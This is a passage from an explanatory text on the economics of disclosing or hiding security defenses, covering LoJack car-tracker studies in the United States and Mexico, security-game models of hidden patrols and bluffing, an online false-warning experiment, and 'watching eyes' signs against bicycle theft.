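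Real defenders may not meet all five premises. A sticker on a door proves little if owners without alarms can buy the same sticker. Good proof, such as an independent test, costs money and may show attackers a weak point. If attackers don't consider why an owner offers no proof, they may assume that owner's target is as likely to be protected as the average target. In the example with 90 protected targets, such attackers would leave the other ten alone even after all the protected owners had shown proof.

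### A hidden car tracker in the United States

Unraveling suggests that protected owners will often want to show their protection, but society does not necessarily gain when they do. Suppose half of all targets are protected, and a thief who will attack one of them succeeds 80 percent of the time against an unprotected target and 20 percent of the time against a protected one. If he can't tell them apart, he succeeds half the time. If he can, he chooses an unprotected one and succeeds 80 percent of the time. LoJack, a device for tracking stolen cars, offers some evidence on the effect of disclosure, because thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had it, while thieves in Mexico knew which models did.

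LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in one of many places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack and roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall. The average loss from a theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

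A thief in an American city with LoJack could know that some cars had it, but not which ones. In the airport table's terms, the existence of the defense was public and its placement was hidden. Installing LoJack therefore did not make an owner's car less likely to be stolen than any other. Any fall in theft benefited all car owners in the area.

Ayres and Levitt (1998) set out to measure this benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on their study, describes data on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people between 1981 and 1994, including local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so the researchers could compare cities that got it at different times.

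They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and fell less in the rest of the state. Every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. They estimated that an additional device in a high-crime area benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but that the buyer received less than a tenth of the benefit.

NBER also reports that after LoJack was introduced, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Crime was changing quickly in those years for other reasons too. But a general fall in crime would probably have changed the rates of other crimes as well, and those did not change appreciably when LoJack arrived. This is evidence that LoJack itself reduced car theft.

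According to the *Lojack* slides, only about 2 percent of cars had a device five years after Lojack entered an area. It may seem surprising that so few devices had such a large effect, since the attacker in the running example gives up only if he thinks protection is at least 83 percent likely.

Protection only makes the attacker in the running example less likely to succeed, but a LoJack signal could also lead the police to a workshop full of stolen cars. NBER reports that LoJack helped to break up 53 such "chop shops" in Los Angeles alone. The attacker in the example would give up at a 2 percent chance of protection if meeting it also cost him about 2,440, or 24 times the prize. A professional thief's risk also grows with each car he steals. According to the slides, if 3 percent of cars have LoJack, a workshop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of getting at least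 one with LoJack, and a workshop that takes in 100 has a 95 percent chance.

### The same tracker on known models in Mexico

In Mexico, LoJack's distributor made an exclusive agreement with Ford to put the device into every new car of certain models in certain states at no charge to the buyer. The program began with the Ford Windstar in Jalisco in 2001. By 2003, it covered nine models and four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. The cars had no stickers, but Ford's distributors publicized which models had the device in the local media, so thieves could know which cars to avoid.

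Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the effect using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. In his main analysis, he compared each group of cars with its own past rather than using the other states as a control group, because thieves might have moved to those states. He allowed for trends in each state, the age of the cars and the number sold.

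| Group of cars | Thefts per year before the program | Estimated change per year |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 (−48 percent) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 (+52 percent) |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8 percent), not statistically significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (+5 percent), not statistically significant |

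Theft of the protected cars fell by almost half. A stolen car counts as a theft even if the police recover it, so this fall reflects thefts that were never attempted. About 18 percent of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without LoJack. The increase was largest in the closest third of these states, within about 320 kilometers, where the risk for these models rose by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks the market for stolen parts explains this pattern, because a thief who supplies parts for a particular model, such as the Windstar, has to steal that model.

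The estimates were fairly similar when he used the most distant states as the control group. The fall in thefts of protected cars was about 43 percent instead of 48, and the rise in thefts of the same models elsewhere did not change.

The 18 percent figure is less certain than it sounds because it leaves out all other car models. There were so many of these cars that the study could easily have missed deflection toward them. The 95 percent range for the change in thefts of these cars in the LoJack states runs from a fall of about 760 a year to a rise of about 165, and a rise that large would cancel the whole gain. Thieves may also have turned to other crimes. Convictions for theft of all kinds rose by about 10 percent in the LoJack states, but this could be due to chance or to the police catching more car thieves.

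After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves could not see who had paid, so owners with and without the service were still pooled. The reduction in theft risk was 44 percent in the second year, compared with 51 percent in the first. The owners who stopped paying seem to have kept most of the deterrent effect, though perhaps thieves didn't know that the service could lapse.

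Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the opposite effects on other owners to whether thieves could tell which cars had LoJack. In Mexico they could, so a thief could avoid it by stealing an unprotected car, whereas a thief in the United States had to steal fewer cars in the area. This explanation fits the evidence, but the programs also differed in how likely a car was to have LoJack, which was a small chance for any car in the United States and near certainty for a few models in Mexico. The countries' police forces and markets for stolen cars differed too. Even in Mexico, the measured effect was a net reduction of about 97 thefts a year.

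### Why owners may choose the wrong visibility

An owner usually considers her own losses when deciding whether to buy a precaution and whether to let thieves see it. Steven Shavell's 1991 article *Individual precautions to prevent theft* compares these private choices with the best ones for society. When thieves can see a precaution, it benefits the owner partly by sending them to somebody else. This doesn't benefit society, so she may spend too much. When thieves can't see it, its deterrent effect is spread over everyone they might rob, so she receives only a small share and may spend too little.

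Bier reaches a similar conclusion about visible defenses against terrorism. When separate owners protect separate sites, each improvement at one site makes an attack on the others more likely, so the other owners improve their defenses too. In this "security race", the owners together spend more than a single defender of all the sites would. She imagines a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 stories use it. If terrorists then attack 99-story buildings instead, society gains very little from the technology, even though the owners of the tallest buildings gain a great deal.

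Some visible precautions protect the neighbors instead of harming them. Bier notes that good computer security can stop a virus from spreading to other users, and that owners then have too little reason to invest in it.

The LoJack studies support the theory more strongly for hidden precautions than for visible ones. American buyers received less than a tenth of the benefits, and Ayres and Levitt conclude that the market supplied too few devices. The theory predicts that buyers will be eager for visible precautions, but when Ford offered a device that halved the risk of theft at no extra charge, the models' market shares did not rise. Insurance may partly explain this, since an insured owner bears only some of the cost of a theft.

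Insurers are better placed than owners to consider the wider effects, because a large insurer also covers many of the neighbors. Bier suggests that insurance could keep owners from spending too much on deflecting attacks. For hidden devices, insurers would need to encourage spending instead. Some American insurers offered discounts for cars with LoJack, but Ayres and Levitt found that the discounts were well below the best level for society.

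A visible precaution can also reveal that there is something worth stealing. Baumann, Denter and Friehe analyze this problem in *Hide or Show?*, where the owner knows the value of her property and the thief does not. In the running example, visible protection deters a thief who expects a prize of 100. If he infers from the protection that the prize is worth 200, his expected gain is 0.2 × 200 − 30 = 10, and he attacks. He leaves alone a house with no visible protection that seems to hold only 35, because his expected gain is 0.8 × 35 − 30 = −2. The owner of a valuable painting may therefore prefer a hidden alarm out of self-interest. Her neighbors also benefit, because a hidden alarm does not divert thieves to them.

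Owners may not always have such a reason, so Gonzalez-Navarro sees a role for regulation. The American requirement to keep LoJack hidden protected other owners, but few people bought the device. The Mexican agreement put it into more cars but pushed some thefts into other states. Ford ended the program in 2006 to cut costs. The LoJack company then began selling to any car owner and expanded to every state, so thieves could no longer identify protected cars by their model. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce theft generally, as in the United States, but his data end in 2004.

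## Secrecy about resources and weak points

The argument that commitment never hurts a defender assumes that the attacker knows her resources and weak points. If he doesn't, she may reveal them by publishing her policy. For example, if a police force announces how often it patrols each district, burglars can work out how many patrols it has.

The earlier example of 100 targets shows how private information can reverse the case for disclosure. Disclosure helps if fewer than 5/6 of the targets are protected, but above that share, silence deters every attacker. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks.

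| Protected targets | If no owner discloses | If every protected owner shows proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 32 | 16 |
| 85 | 0 | 12 |
| 90 | 0 | 8 |

Silence works in the last two rows because attackers know how common protection is. If 90 of the 100 targets were protected but attackers believed that only 50 were, they would attack all 100 and succeed 26 times on average. A government in this position should publish the share of protected targets and keep the list secret.

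Which side has private information also matters. In the model by Bier and her coauthors, only the attacker has private information, and the defender prefers disclosure. Zhuang and colleagues report a similar result from another model, in which the attacker's private information did not change the defender's preference for truthful disclosure.

### Guards that give away a weak site

A defender who says nothing about her weak points may still reveal them by where she spends her money. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who divides her resources between two sites before the attacker chooses one. Only she knows how vulnerable one of the sites is. If that site is very vulnerable, spending more on it reduces the expected damage from an attack there, but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker and make an attack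 more likely.

Suppose the sites are a power plant and a port, and the defender loses 100 if an attack on either succeeds. An attack on the port succeeds with probability 0.5. An attack on the plant succeeds with probability 0.6 if the plant is weak and 0.3 if it is sound, and guards at the plant reduce both probabilities by 0.05. Attackers think the plant is equally likely to be weak or sound. One attacker in four attacks the plant regardless of his chances, and the others choose the site where they think they are more likely to succeed. A defender with a weak plant can expect the following losses, excluding the cost of the guards.

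| When defenders guard the plant | What attackers learn from the guards | Expected loss if the plant is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | 52.5 |
| Only if it is weak | That it is weak | 55 |
| Always | Nothing | 51.25 |

If only defenders with weak plants post guards, the guards show attackers that the plant is weak. An attack on the plant is then less likely to succeed, but the defender's loss rises because every attacker now chooses the plant.

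But the guards would not remain a reliable sign of weakness. A defender with a sound plant loses 45 on average if she posts no guards. If she posts them and attackers conclude that her plant is weak, they all attack a site where they succeed only one time in four, and she loses 25. So she has a reason to copy the defender with the weak plant, and once she does, attackers learn nothing from the guards.

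Powell finds that when an extra dollar buys no more safety at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one, the defender pools, meaning that she allocates her resources the same way however vulnerable the site is.

If extra protection reduces risk more at more vulnerable sites, protecting them may matter more than secrecy. For example, if guards reduced the probability of a successful attack on the weak plant from 0.6 to 0.4, attackers who inferred its weakness from the guards would still have a better chance at the port. The defender would lose 47.5 instead of 52.5 and would have no reason to disguise what she was doing.

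Zhuang and colleagues interpret Powell's pooling as secrecy, although the attacker can see the whole allocation. The defender hides only the vulnerability that might have led her to choose a different allocation.

This result could justify uniform security rules. A standard that applies to every plant wastes some money on sound plants, but it doesn't show attackers which plants are weak. This argument applies only to weaknesses that attackers don't already know about. Bier criticized minimum grants to every American state, and the argument would not justify those grants to the extent that the differences between New York and Wyoming are public knowledge.

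### A police station that can hide a patrol

Under the theory of commitment, a security force should announce its policy, but in practice many forces combine uniformed and plainclothes officers. In *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games* (2017), Guo, An and colleagues suggest that the theory leaves out what an announcement reveals about the number of officers. They develop the idea in a second 2017 paper, *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*.

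In their main example, a police station protects three districts, A, B and C. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. An attack on a district without a patrol gains the attacker 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the station loses the same amount. If the district has a patrol, neither side gains or loses anything.

With one patrol, the station covers A and B half the time each and loses 6 on average. With two patrols, if it reveals both and commits to a public policy, it covers A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 from any of the three districts, so the station loses 1.5 on average. It has to cover C some of the time because the attacker would otherwise go there.

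If the second patrol uses an unmarked car, the attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell whether there is another. An attack on A or B is worth 6 to him on a one-patrol day and nothing on a two-patrol day, when the station keeps one patrol in each. His average gain is therefore 3, more than the 2 he could get in C. Because he never goes to C, the station can leave it open and lose nothing on two-patrol days. Its average loss over both kinds of day falls from 3.75 to 3.

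Secrecy works here even if the attacker is naive and believes that the one patrol he sees is the only one, because he still attacks A or B. Secrecy in this simple form would fail if two-patrol days made up more than two thirds of all days. An attacker who knew this would expect less than 2 from A or B and would prefer C.

Guo and colleagues then change one number so that the station gains 8 if it catches an attacker in C, perhaps because an arrest there is especially useful. The table gives the station's average payoff on a two-patrol day.

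| Station's payoff for catching an attacker in C | Both patrols and the policy are public | One patrol is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The public policy still makes the attacker indifferent between the districts, and he breaks the tie in the station's favor by choosing C. The station catches him there one time in four, so its expected payoff is 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. A station that hides a patrol gets nothing from the new reward, because the attacker stays away from C.

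The comparison combines hiding the number of patrols with hiding the patrol policy, which a real station could decide separately. The station could publish one policy for one-patrol days and another for two-patrol days, without revealing which kind of day it is. In the original version of the example, it would then lose 3 on average, the same as when it hides the second patrol and publishes nothing. The example therefore supports hiding the number of patrols, but not necessarily hiding the policy.

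### How opposed the two sides have to be

The original example is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, every type of defender does at least as well in an equilibrium where she can hide resources as she would by revealing them and committing publicly.

In a zero-sum game, the coverage that a defender would publish limits the attacker's average gain, whatever he does. The limit still holds if she uses the same coverage in secret. If he doesn't know how many resources she has, he may choose a target that isn't his best option, and then she does even better.

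Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* that the defender in a zero-sum game cannot reduce the attacker's average gain by revealing more, because he can ignore anything she reveals and still secure the same average gain.

Outside zero-sum games, secrecy may be worse for the defender than public commitment. Guo and colleagues show this for cases where the possible numbers of resources are so similar that the same targets attract the attacker whatever the number. These games have an equilibrium in which the attacker chooses among those targets with the same probabilities however many resources he sees. Hiding some resources therefore doesn't change what he does, and no type of defender does better than she would with public commitment.

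To find where secrecy becomes better for the defender than commitment, they generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight defender resources. Each of the defender's payoffs was a weighted average of the negative of the attacker's payoff and an independent random number. A weight of 1 on the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum, and a weight of 0 makes the two sides' payoffs unrelated. On average over 1,000 games, commitment was better for the defender at a weight of 0.9, the two were about equal at 0.93, and secrecy was better at 0.95.

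Guo and colleagues describe this weight as controlling the correlation between the payoffs, but it is not itself a correlation coefficient. With their method of drawing payoffs, a weight of 0.93 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.997, so the game has to be almost exactly zero-sum before secrecy is better.

They argue that many security problems are close to zero-sum, which would help to explain why police forces use both secrecy and visible commitment. But they acknowledge that zero-sum models are at best an approximation, since each side may ignore the other's costs. In the running example, the attacker spends 30 on an attempt, and the defender gains nothing from that. Few real conflicts are likely to be strictly zero-sum.

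However, the comparison favors commitment because it assumes that the attacker observes the public policy perfectly, which Guo and colleagues consider unrealistic. If he observes it poorly, commitment helps the defender less, and secrecy may be better even when the two sides' interests are less opposed.

In the simulations, defenders with unusually few or unusually many resources gained most from secrecy. Guo and colleagues explain that the attacker in effect prepares for an average defender, so an average defender gains little by keeping its resources secret. They report that the defender's equilibrium policy held up well both when the two sides valued the targets differently by up to 20 percent and when the attacker picked a target at random up to 20 percent of the time.

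The effect of secrecy also depends on how attackers compare targets. *Cognitive Biases* (2022) examines this in a case study of port security with invented data. If an attacker decides to hit one particular target without ranking the alternatives, hiding or publicizing the defenses may not change the expected risk. The attacker in the running example also has only one target, but the defender's choice matters there because that attacker is willing to give up.

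### Other reasons for secrecy

*Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) brings together the game-theoretic work on why a defender might not want to disclose her defenses. Zhuang and colleagues discuss several of these reasons in a separate 2010 paper.

They give most attention to private information. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggests that a defender without private information should always prefer truthful disclosure, as long as it costs her no more than secrecy or deception. A defender with private information can use secrecy or deception to look like a type of defender that interests attackers less, because that type's target is less valuable, better defended or not worth the cost of an attack. She can also use them to distinguish herself from a type that interests attackers more.

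The cost of disclosure can be reason enough for secrecy. Zhuang and colleagues consider this explanation trivial, so they study only cases in which disclosure is the cheapest option. Even then, they find equilibria in which some defenders strictly prefer secrecy or deception.

The attacker's limited reasoning may be another reason. Zhuang and colleagues cite work by Vincent Crawford (2003), in which deceptive signals survive in equilibrium because some players are not fully rational, even though sending a signal costs nothing.

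### Probing and leaks

Attackers can often investigate a defense before committing to a full attack. Suppose that, in the example with 90 protected targets, each attacker first tests his target once. The test succeeds as often as a real attack would, which is 80 percent of the time at an unprotected target and 20 percent at a protected one.

On average, the test gets through at eight unprotected targets and 18 protected ones. An attacker whose test got through therefore thinks that his target is protected with probability 18/26, or 69 percent. This is below 5/6, so he attacks. The owners suffer ten successful attacks, compared with eight under full disclosure and none without the tests. Tests that are often wrong can therefore be worse for the owners than publishing the list, because they lead attackers to strike some protected targets as well.

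The owners can still preserve their secret by raising the cost of testing. A test is worth 2.2 to an attacker on average, so he won't run one if it costs him more than that. Owners may be able to raise the cost enough by detecting intruders' tests and reporting them to the police. They need to do this before attackers have learned much, since a secret weak point is of no use to its owner once attackers have found it.

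Secrecy also stops helping the defender if attackers can observe her earlier investments. In one version of the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender invested in during the previous one. The defender can then benefit from secrecy or deception for only one period, because the attacker can work out her type by comparing her signal with her actual investment. Secrecy can last longer if her past investments stay hidden.

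Even if attackers neither test nor watch the defenses, someone on the defender's side may reveal secrets about them. Fenster (2014) argues in *The Implausibility of Secrecy* that government secrecy often fails. His examples include the WikiLeaks disclosures and senior American officials who gave flattering confidential information to sympathetic reporters. These cases concern government information in general, and some defensive secrets may be easier to keep, such as a patrol roster, which has to stay secret only until the shift ends, whereas a flaw in a building may have to stay secret for decades.

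The harm from a leak depends on which targets the defender has left unprotected. On a two-patrol day, the police station that hides a patrol leaves C unguarded. If the attacker finds out and the station doesn't notice, he attacks C and the station loses 2, compared with 1.5 under a public policy. Hiding the patrol is still better here unless the chance of a leak is above 75 percent. A leak is worse for the owners of the 100 targets. If someone leaks the list of protected targets, the expected number of successful attacks rises from zero to eight.

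### When silence looks like weakness

Attackers may infer that a silent defender is hiding a weakness. In the unraveling argument from the previous section, this inference forces all but the weakest defenders to disclose. One premise of that argument is that every defender is better off if attackers think she is stronger.

This premise is false for the police station. A station with two patrols benefits from appearing to have only one, because an attacker who knew its real strength would go to C. The defender with the sound power plant also gains if attackers think the plant is weak. In both examples, the attacker will strike somewhere, and the stronger defender wants him to strike where he is likely to fail. She doesn't want to prove her strength, so attackers can't infer weakness from her silence.

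Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker interprets surprises unfavorably for the station. If a station shows a number of patrols that he didn't expect any station to show, he concludes that it has no others. Even under this assumption, the station in their example prefers to hide its second patrol.

The objection has more force when a strong defense would make the attacker give up altogether. Protected owners then want him to know they are protected, and will stay silent only if silence already keeps him away. Owners can make silence less informative by agreeing never to discuss their defenses, whether strong or weak. Such a rule can work despite some exceptions, as long as enough of the silent owners are protected.

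## Bluffing in signaling games

A defender who cannot prove that she is protected, and gains nothing from silence, may try a false claim. In the earlier example of 100 targets, half of them protected, suppose every owner can put up a sign claiming protection. The signs are free and attackers can't check them. If attackers believed the signs, every unprotected owner would put one up, because she loses 80 on average when attacked. All 100 targets would then have signs, and an attacker who saw one would still think there was a 50% chance that the target was protected. He therefore attacks, and 50 attacks succeed, the same number as without signs.

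Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) defines it as a message whose choice doesn't affect either side's payoff. Cheap talk can still be truthful if different senders want different responses, but here every owner wants to be left alone. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) find a similar problem in cyber deterrence, where a defender can rarely prove that she can retaliate. Their model has no equilibrium in which cheap talk always reveals her true ability.

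### What can sustain a bluff

Attackers can learn something from a claim of protection if making it costs some owners more than others. For example, a sign that kept attackers away would save an unprotected owner 80 but a protected owner only 20. Charging everyone the same price would not help, because at a price of 50 only unprotected owners would want the sign. To be fully reliable, the sign must cost protected owners less than 20 and unprotected owners more than 80.

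When the difference in cost is smaller, some owners bluff. Suppose the sign is free for protected owners but costs the others 40, perhaps because they must install convincing fake equipment. Bluffing would pay if no unprotected owner did it, because attackers would trust the signs, but if they all did it, attackers would ignore the signs and the 40 would be wasted. In equilibrium, one unprotected owner in five puts up a sign. Fifty of the 60 signs are then true, which is the 5/6 share at which an attacker is indifferent, and attackers strike half of the targets that have signs.

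| | No signs, or free signs | Signs that cost bluffers 40 | Only true signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a protected owner | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Average loss of an unprotected owner | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected successful attacks | 50 | 41 | 40 |

The unprotected owners gain nothing from being able to bluff, because fake equipment costs them as much as it saves them in losses from attacks. But their bluffs cost each protected owner 10 by making true signs less believable. If faking cost only 20, attackers would strike three quarters of the targets with signs instead of half.

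Bluffs may also work because some attackers don't think them through. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the D-Day landings in Normandy. In some of the leading cases in his model, rational players exploit less rational ones with lies that carry no direct penalty, but do not fall for such lies themselves.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 attackers believe any sign, and the other 70 realize that every owner would put one up. Free signs then keep 30 attackers away, and the expected number of successful attacks falls from 50 to 35. But limited reasoning can also hurt the owners, if an attacker decides that only somebody without an alarm would bother with a sign and attacks for that reason.

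In slides from an earlier talk with the same title, Crawford (2001) says he is concerned with lies about intentions, not about private information. A police force lies about its intentions when it announces a patrol in one district but sends it to another. Exaggerating how many patrols it has would be a lie about private information, the usual subject of signaling games.

### A weak defender who imitates a strong one

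In the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the defender's signals concern only her choice between patrols and a capital investment. In one two-period example, the defender is either weak or strong. An attack succeeds with probability 1/3 against a weak defender's patrols and 1/5 against a strong defender's. Success is worth 20 to the attacker, who initially puts the probability that the defender is weak at 0.9. Telling the truth about her choice costs the defender nothing, silence costs 1 and a false claim costs 2.

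If an attack costs 6, the attacker gains 2/3 on average by attacking a weak defender and loses 2 by attacking a strong one. Both types choose patrols in the first period. The strong defender always stays silent about it. The weak one tells the truth two times in three and stays silent one time in three. An attacker who hears the truth knows that she is weak, and attacks. If he meets silence, his belief that she is weak is

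(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.75.

The attacker's expected gain in the first period is then 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, so he is willing to randomize. He attacks a silent defender with probability 17/20. The probability that he doesn't attack must therefore be 3/20, as in the paper's table, and not 13/20, as in its text.

A weak defender loses 6.67 on average in the first period if she tells the truth. If she stays silent, she loses 1 for doing so plus 17/20 of 6.67, which is the same total. Under the definitions used so far, her silence is secrecy and not a bluff, but she uses it as a bluffer would, to seem stronger than she is. Silence can suggest strength here because no defender can prove how good her patrols are, as a strong defender could in the unraveling argument.

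However, these probabilities balance the weak defender's losses in the first period only. If she tells the truth, the attacker is certain to attack again in the second period. If she stays silent, he attacks again only if his first attack succeeded, so the probability of a second-period attack is at most about 43 percent. Over both periods, she would do better to stay silent every time, so the reported mixture doesn't seem to be an equilibrium of the whole game.

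A related problem affects the result for an attack cost of 4. There, the strong defender stays silent in the first period and is attacked anyway, but the attacker has learned her type and doesn't attack her in the second. It is hard to see why a weak defender wouldn't accept a loss of 1 for the same benefit. The paper's algorithm seems to rule this out by recalculating the attacker's later beliefs whenever a defender changes her signal, as if he knew about the change.

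### Claiming patrols that do not exist

Outright bluffs appear when only the defender knows her cost of patrolling. This cost is low for nine defenders in ten and 4 higher for the tenth, perhaps because her constituents dislike patrols. Patrols are now equally effective for both types, reducing an attacker's chance of success to 1/3. A new capital investment reduces it only to 1/2, but half of that effect carries over to the next period.

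Suppose an attack costs 8. The attacker would expect to win 6.67 against patrols and 10 against a new investment, so only patrols deter him. The defender with expensive patrols has three main options in the first period. She can pay 4 for patrols, invest and admit it (which leads to an attack that costs her 10 on average), or invest and falsely claim to have patrols, which costs her 2. She chooses the false claim. The attacker knows that she may be lying, but he expects to win only 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 by attacking a defender who claims patrols, so he stays away.

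The bluff works because most of the defenders who claim to have patrols do have them. These honest defenders have no reason to bluff, since patrols cost them less than a false claim would. The attacker would attack only if more than 40 percent of the claims were false. Below that share, the bluffs don't harm the honest defenders, unlike the fake signs in the running example.

Zhuang and colleagues solved this case for several attack costs, first for an attacker who learns after each period what the defender invested in, and then for one who never learns this.

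| Cost of an attack | Attacker learns past investments | Attacker does not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No bluff, he always attacks | Not reported |
| 6 | Bluff in period 2 | No bluff, he always attacks |
| 8 | Bluff in period 1 | Bluff in period 1 |
| 9 | Not reported | Bluff in both periods |
| 10 | No bluff, he never attacks | No bluff, he never attacks |

Bluffing helps the defender only when the cost of attacking is in a middle range, where the attacker's decision depends on what he believes about the defense. If the cost is low enough, he ignores all signals. If it is high enough, he stays away even from a defender who admits to the weaker defense.

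When an attack costs 8, discovering the bluff after one period doesn't help the attacker. The defender's first investment keeps half its effect in the second period and, together with a new investment, reduces the attacker's expected winnings to 8, so he doesn't attack. The defender therefore needs the bluff only in the first period, while she builds up her defense.

Apart from the mixed example above, the two-period game allows only equilibria without randomization, like the one-period model of Zhuang and Bier that it extends. Zhuang and colleagues expect that allowing randomization in general would produce more secrecy and deception. An extensive computer search found no secrecy or deception when the defender's private information affected only her future payoffs.

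They describe such equilibria as rarer in their model than secrecy and deception are in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes common knowledge and full rationality, which would fit Crawford's explanation. Real defenders may also bluff more often than they should.

### False warnings in an online experiment

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to warnings that may be false. Players recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk played employees stealing data from their company's computers. In each of 100 trials, two security analysts monitored two of six computers, and the player chose one of the six. The screen showed how much the player would win if the computer was unmonitored, how much they would lose if it was monitored, and how often the analysts monitored it. After the choice, a message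 sometimes warned the player that the computer was being monitored. The player then either attacked or withdrew for a score of zero.

The warning always appeared when an analyst was monitoring the computer, and sometimes when none was. An algorithm set the rate of false warnings so that attacking after a warning would gain nothing on average. For example, analysts monitored one computer 36 percent of the time, and an attacker would gain 5 points if it was unmonitored and lose 5 if it was monitored. A false warning appeared another 36 percent of the time, so half of the computer's warnings were false. The defender commits to this rule in advance, which a defender in an ordinary signaling game cannot do.

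| Group | Players analyzed | Trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4 percent |
| Warnings, some of them false | 98 | 79.4 percent |
| The same, and players see how often the warning is false | 96 | 81.1 percent |

A perfectly rational attacker who withdrew whenever he was indifferent would have attacked in only 33 percent of trials. The warnings reduced attacks, but the attack rate stayed well above that level. Warnings appeared in about two thirds of trials, so even if players attacked every time there was no warning, they must have ignored roughly 70 percent of the warnings. Telling players how often a warning was false made little difference.

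The prediction of 33 percent was fragile because it depended on players withdrawing when they would lose nothing on average by attacking. Anyone who found attacking more fun had a reason to ignore the warning. The stakes were also small. Players received $1 plus two cents for each point, up to a bonus of $4.50, whereas a real employee who ignored a true warning could lose his job or go to prison.

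The experiment also had no group that saw only true warnings, so it shows that a mixture of true and false warnings is better for the defender than no warnings, but not that the false ones helped. If all the warnings had been true and players had obeyed them, they would have attacked in 67 percent of trials, less often than with the mixture. Some players may have learned from the false warnings to ignore the true ones.

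Cranford and colleagues built a model of how players learn, in which an attacker bases his expectations on similar past experiences and gives more weight to recent and frequent ones. An attacker who ignores a warning and wins is more likely to ignore the next one. In a companion paper, *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (2020), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues explored warnings adapted to the individual attacker. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) later developed an algorithm to allow for the uncertainty with which real people process such information.

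### "We are watching you" signs at bicycle racks

Bicycle thieves at Newcastle University had more to lose than the players in the online game. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, put up signs at three places on campus where theft was common. The signs showed a pair of staring eyes, the paper's title and the local police logo. The message was partly true, because the campus already had cameras and security patrols. But the university changed neither during the study, so any thief who took the signs to mean extra surveillance was mistaken.

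| Reported thefts | Year before the signs | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Three places with signs | 39 | 15 |
| Rest of the campus | 31 | 51 |
| Place not recorded | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 68 |

Thefts fell by 62 percent where there were signs and rose by 65 percent elsewhere, so the campus as a whole gained almost nothing. Of the 51 thefts elsewhere, 21 were at 14 places with no thefts the year before. The university owned every rack, so it still bore the deflected thefts, unlike a private owner who diverts a burglar to someone else's house.

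The researchers had chosen the three places because of their high theft rates, so thefts there were likely to fall somewhat even without signs. This probably explains only a small part of the result. The three places had accounted for nearly half of all thefts over several years, but for only 15 of the 66 thefts with a known location in the year after the signs went up.

Nettle and colleagues could not tell whether thieves reasoned that there might be new cameras or simply reacted to the eyes. They did not test the eyes and the message separately. They also did not know how many thieves were involved, so a single gang that changed its habits could have produced the whole effect.

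The researchers suggest that signs at every rack might reduce theft overall. This is uncertain, because the signs may have worked by making the other racks look unwatched. If every rack had a sign, thieves could no longer use the signs to choose between racks, and total theft would fall only if they left the campus or gave up. The effect did not fade within the year, with eight thefts near the signs in the first six months and seven in the next six. The researchers thought it might fade once thieves learned that the signs had brought no new surveillance, and proposed adding occasional real surveillance to keep the signs believable.

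### The cost of being found out

Cheap-talk models assume that nobody can detect a lie. In practice, an attacker may discover one by testing the defense, and then doubt the defender's other claims.

Suppose a defender has ten targets, nine of them protected, and attackers trust what she says about each. Without that trust, they would assume that half her targets were protected and attack all ten, whatever she said. If she admits that the tenth is unprotected, an attacker strikes it and she loses 80 on average. If she claims that it is protected, she loses nothing unless the bluff is exposed. In that case attackers strike all ten, and she loses an average of 80 on the unprotected target and 20 on each of the other nine, or 260 in total. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 80/260, or about 31 percent.

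The two-period game does not include the loss of credibility that bluffing can cause. An attacker who catches the defender bluffing learns her type, but the defender has no record of honesty to damage. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deception might help a defender in the short term but damage her credibility in the long term, and they leave this to future research.

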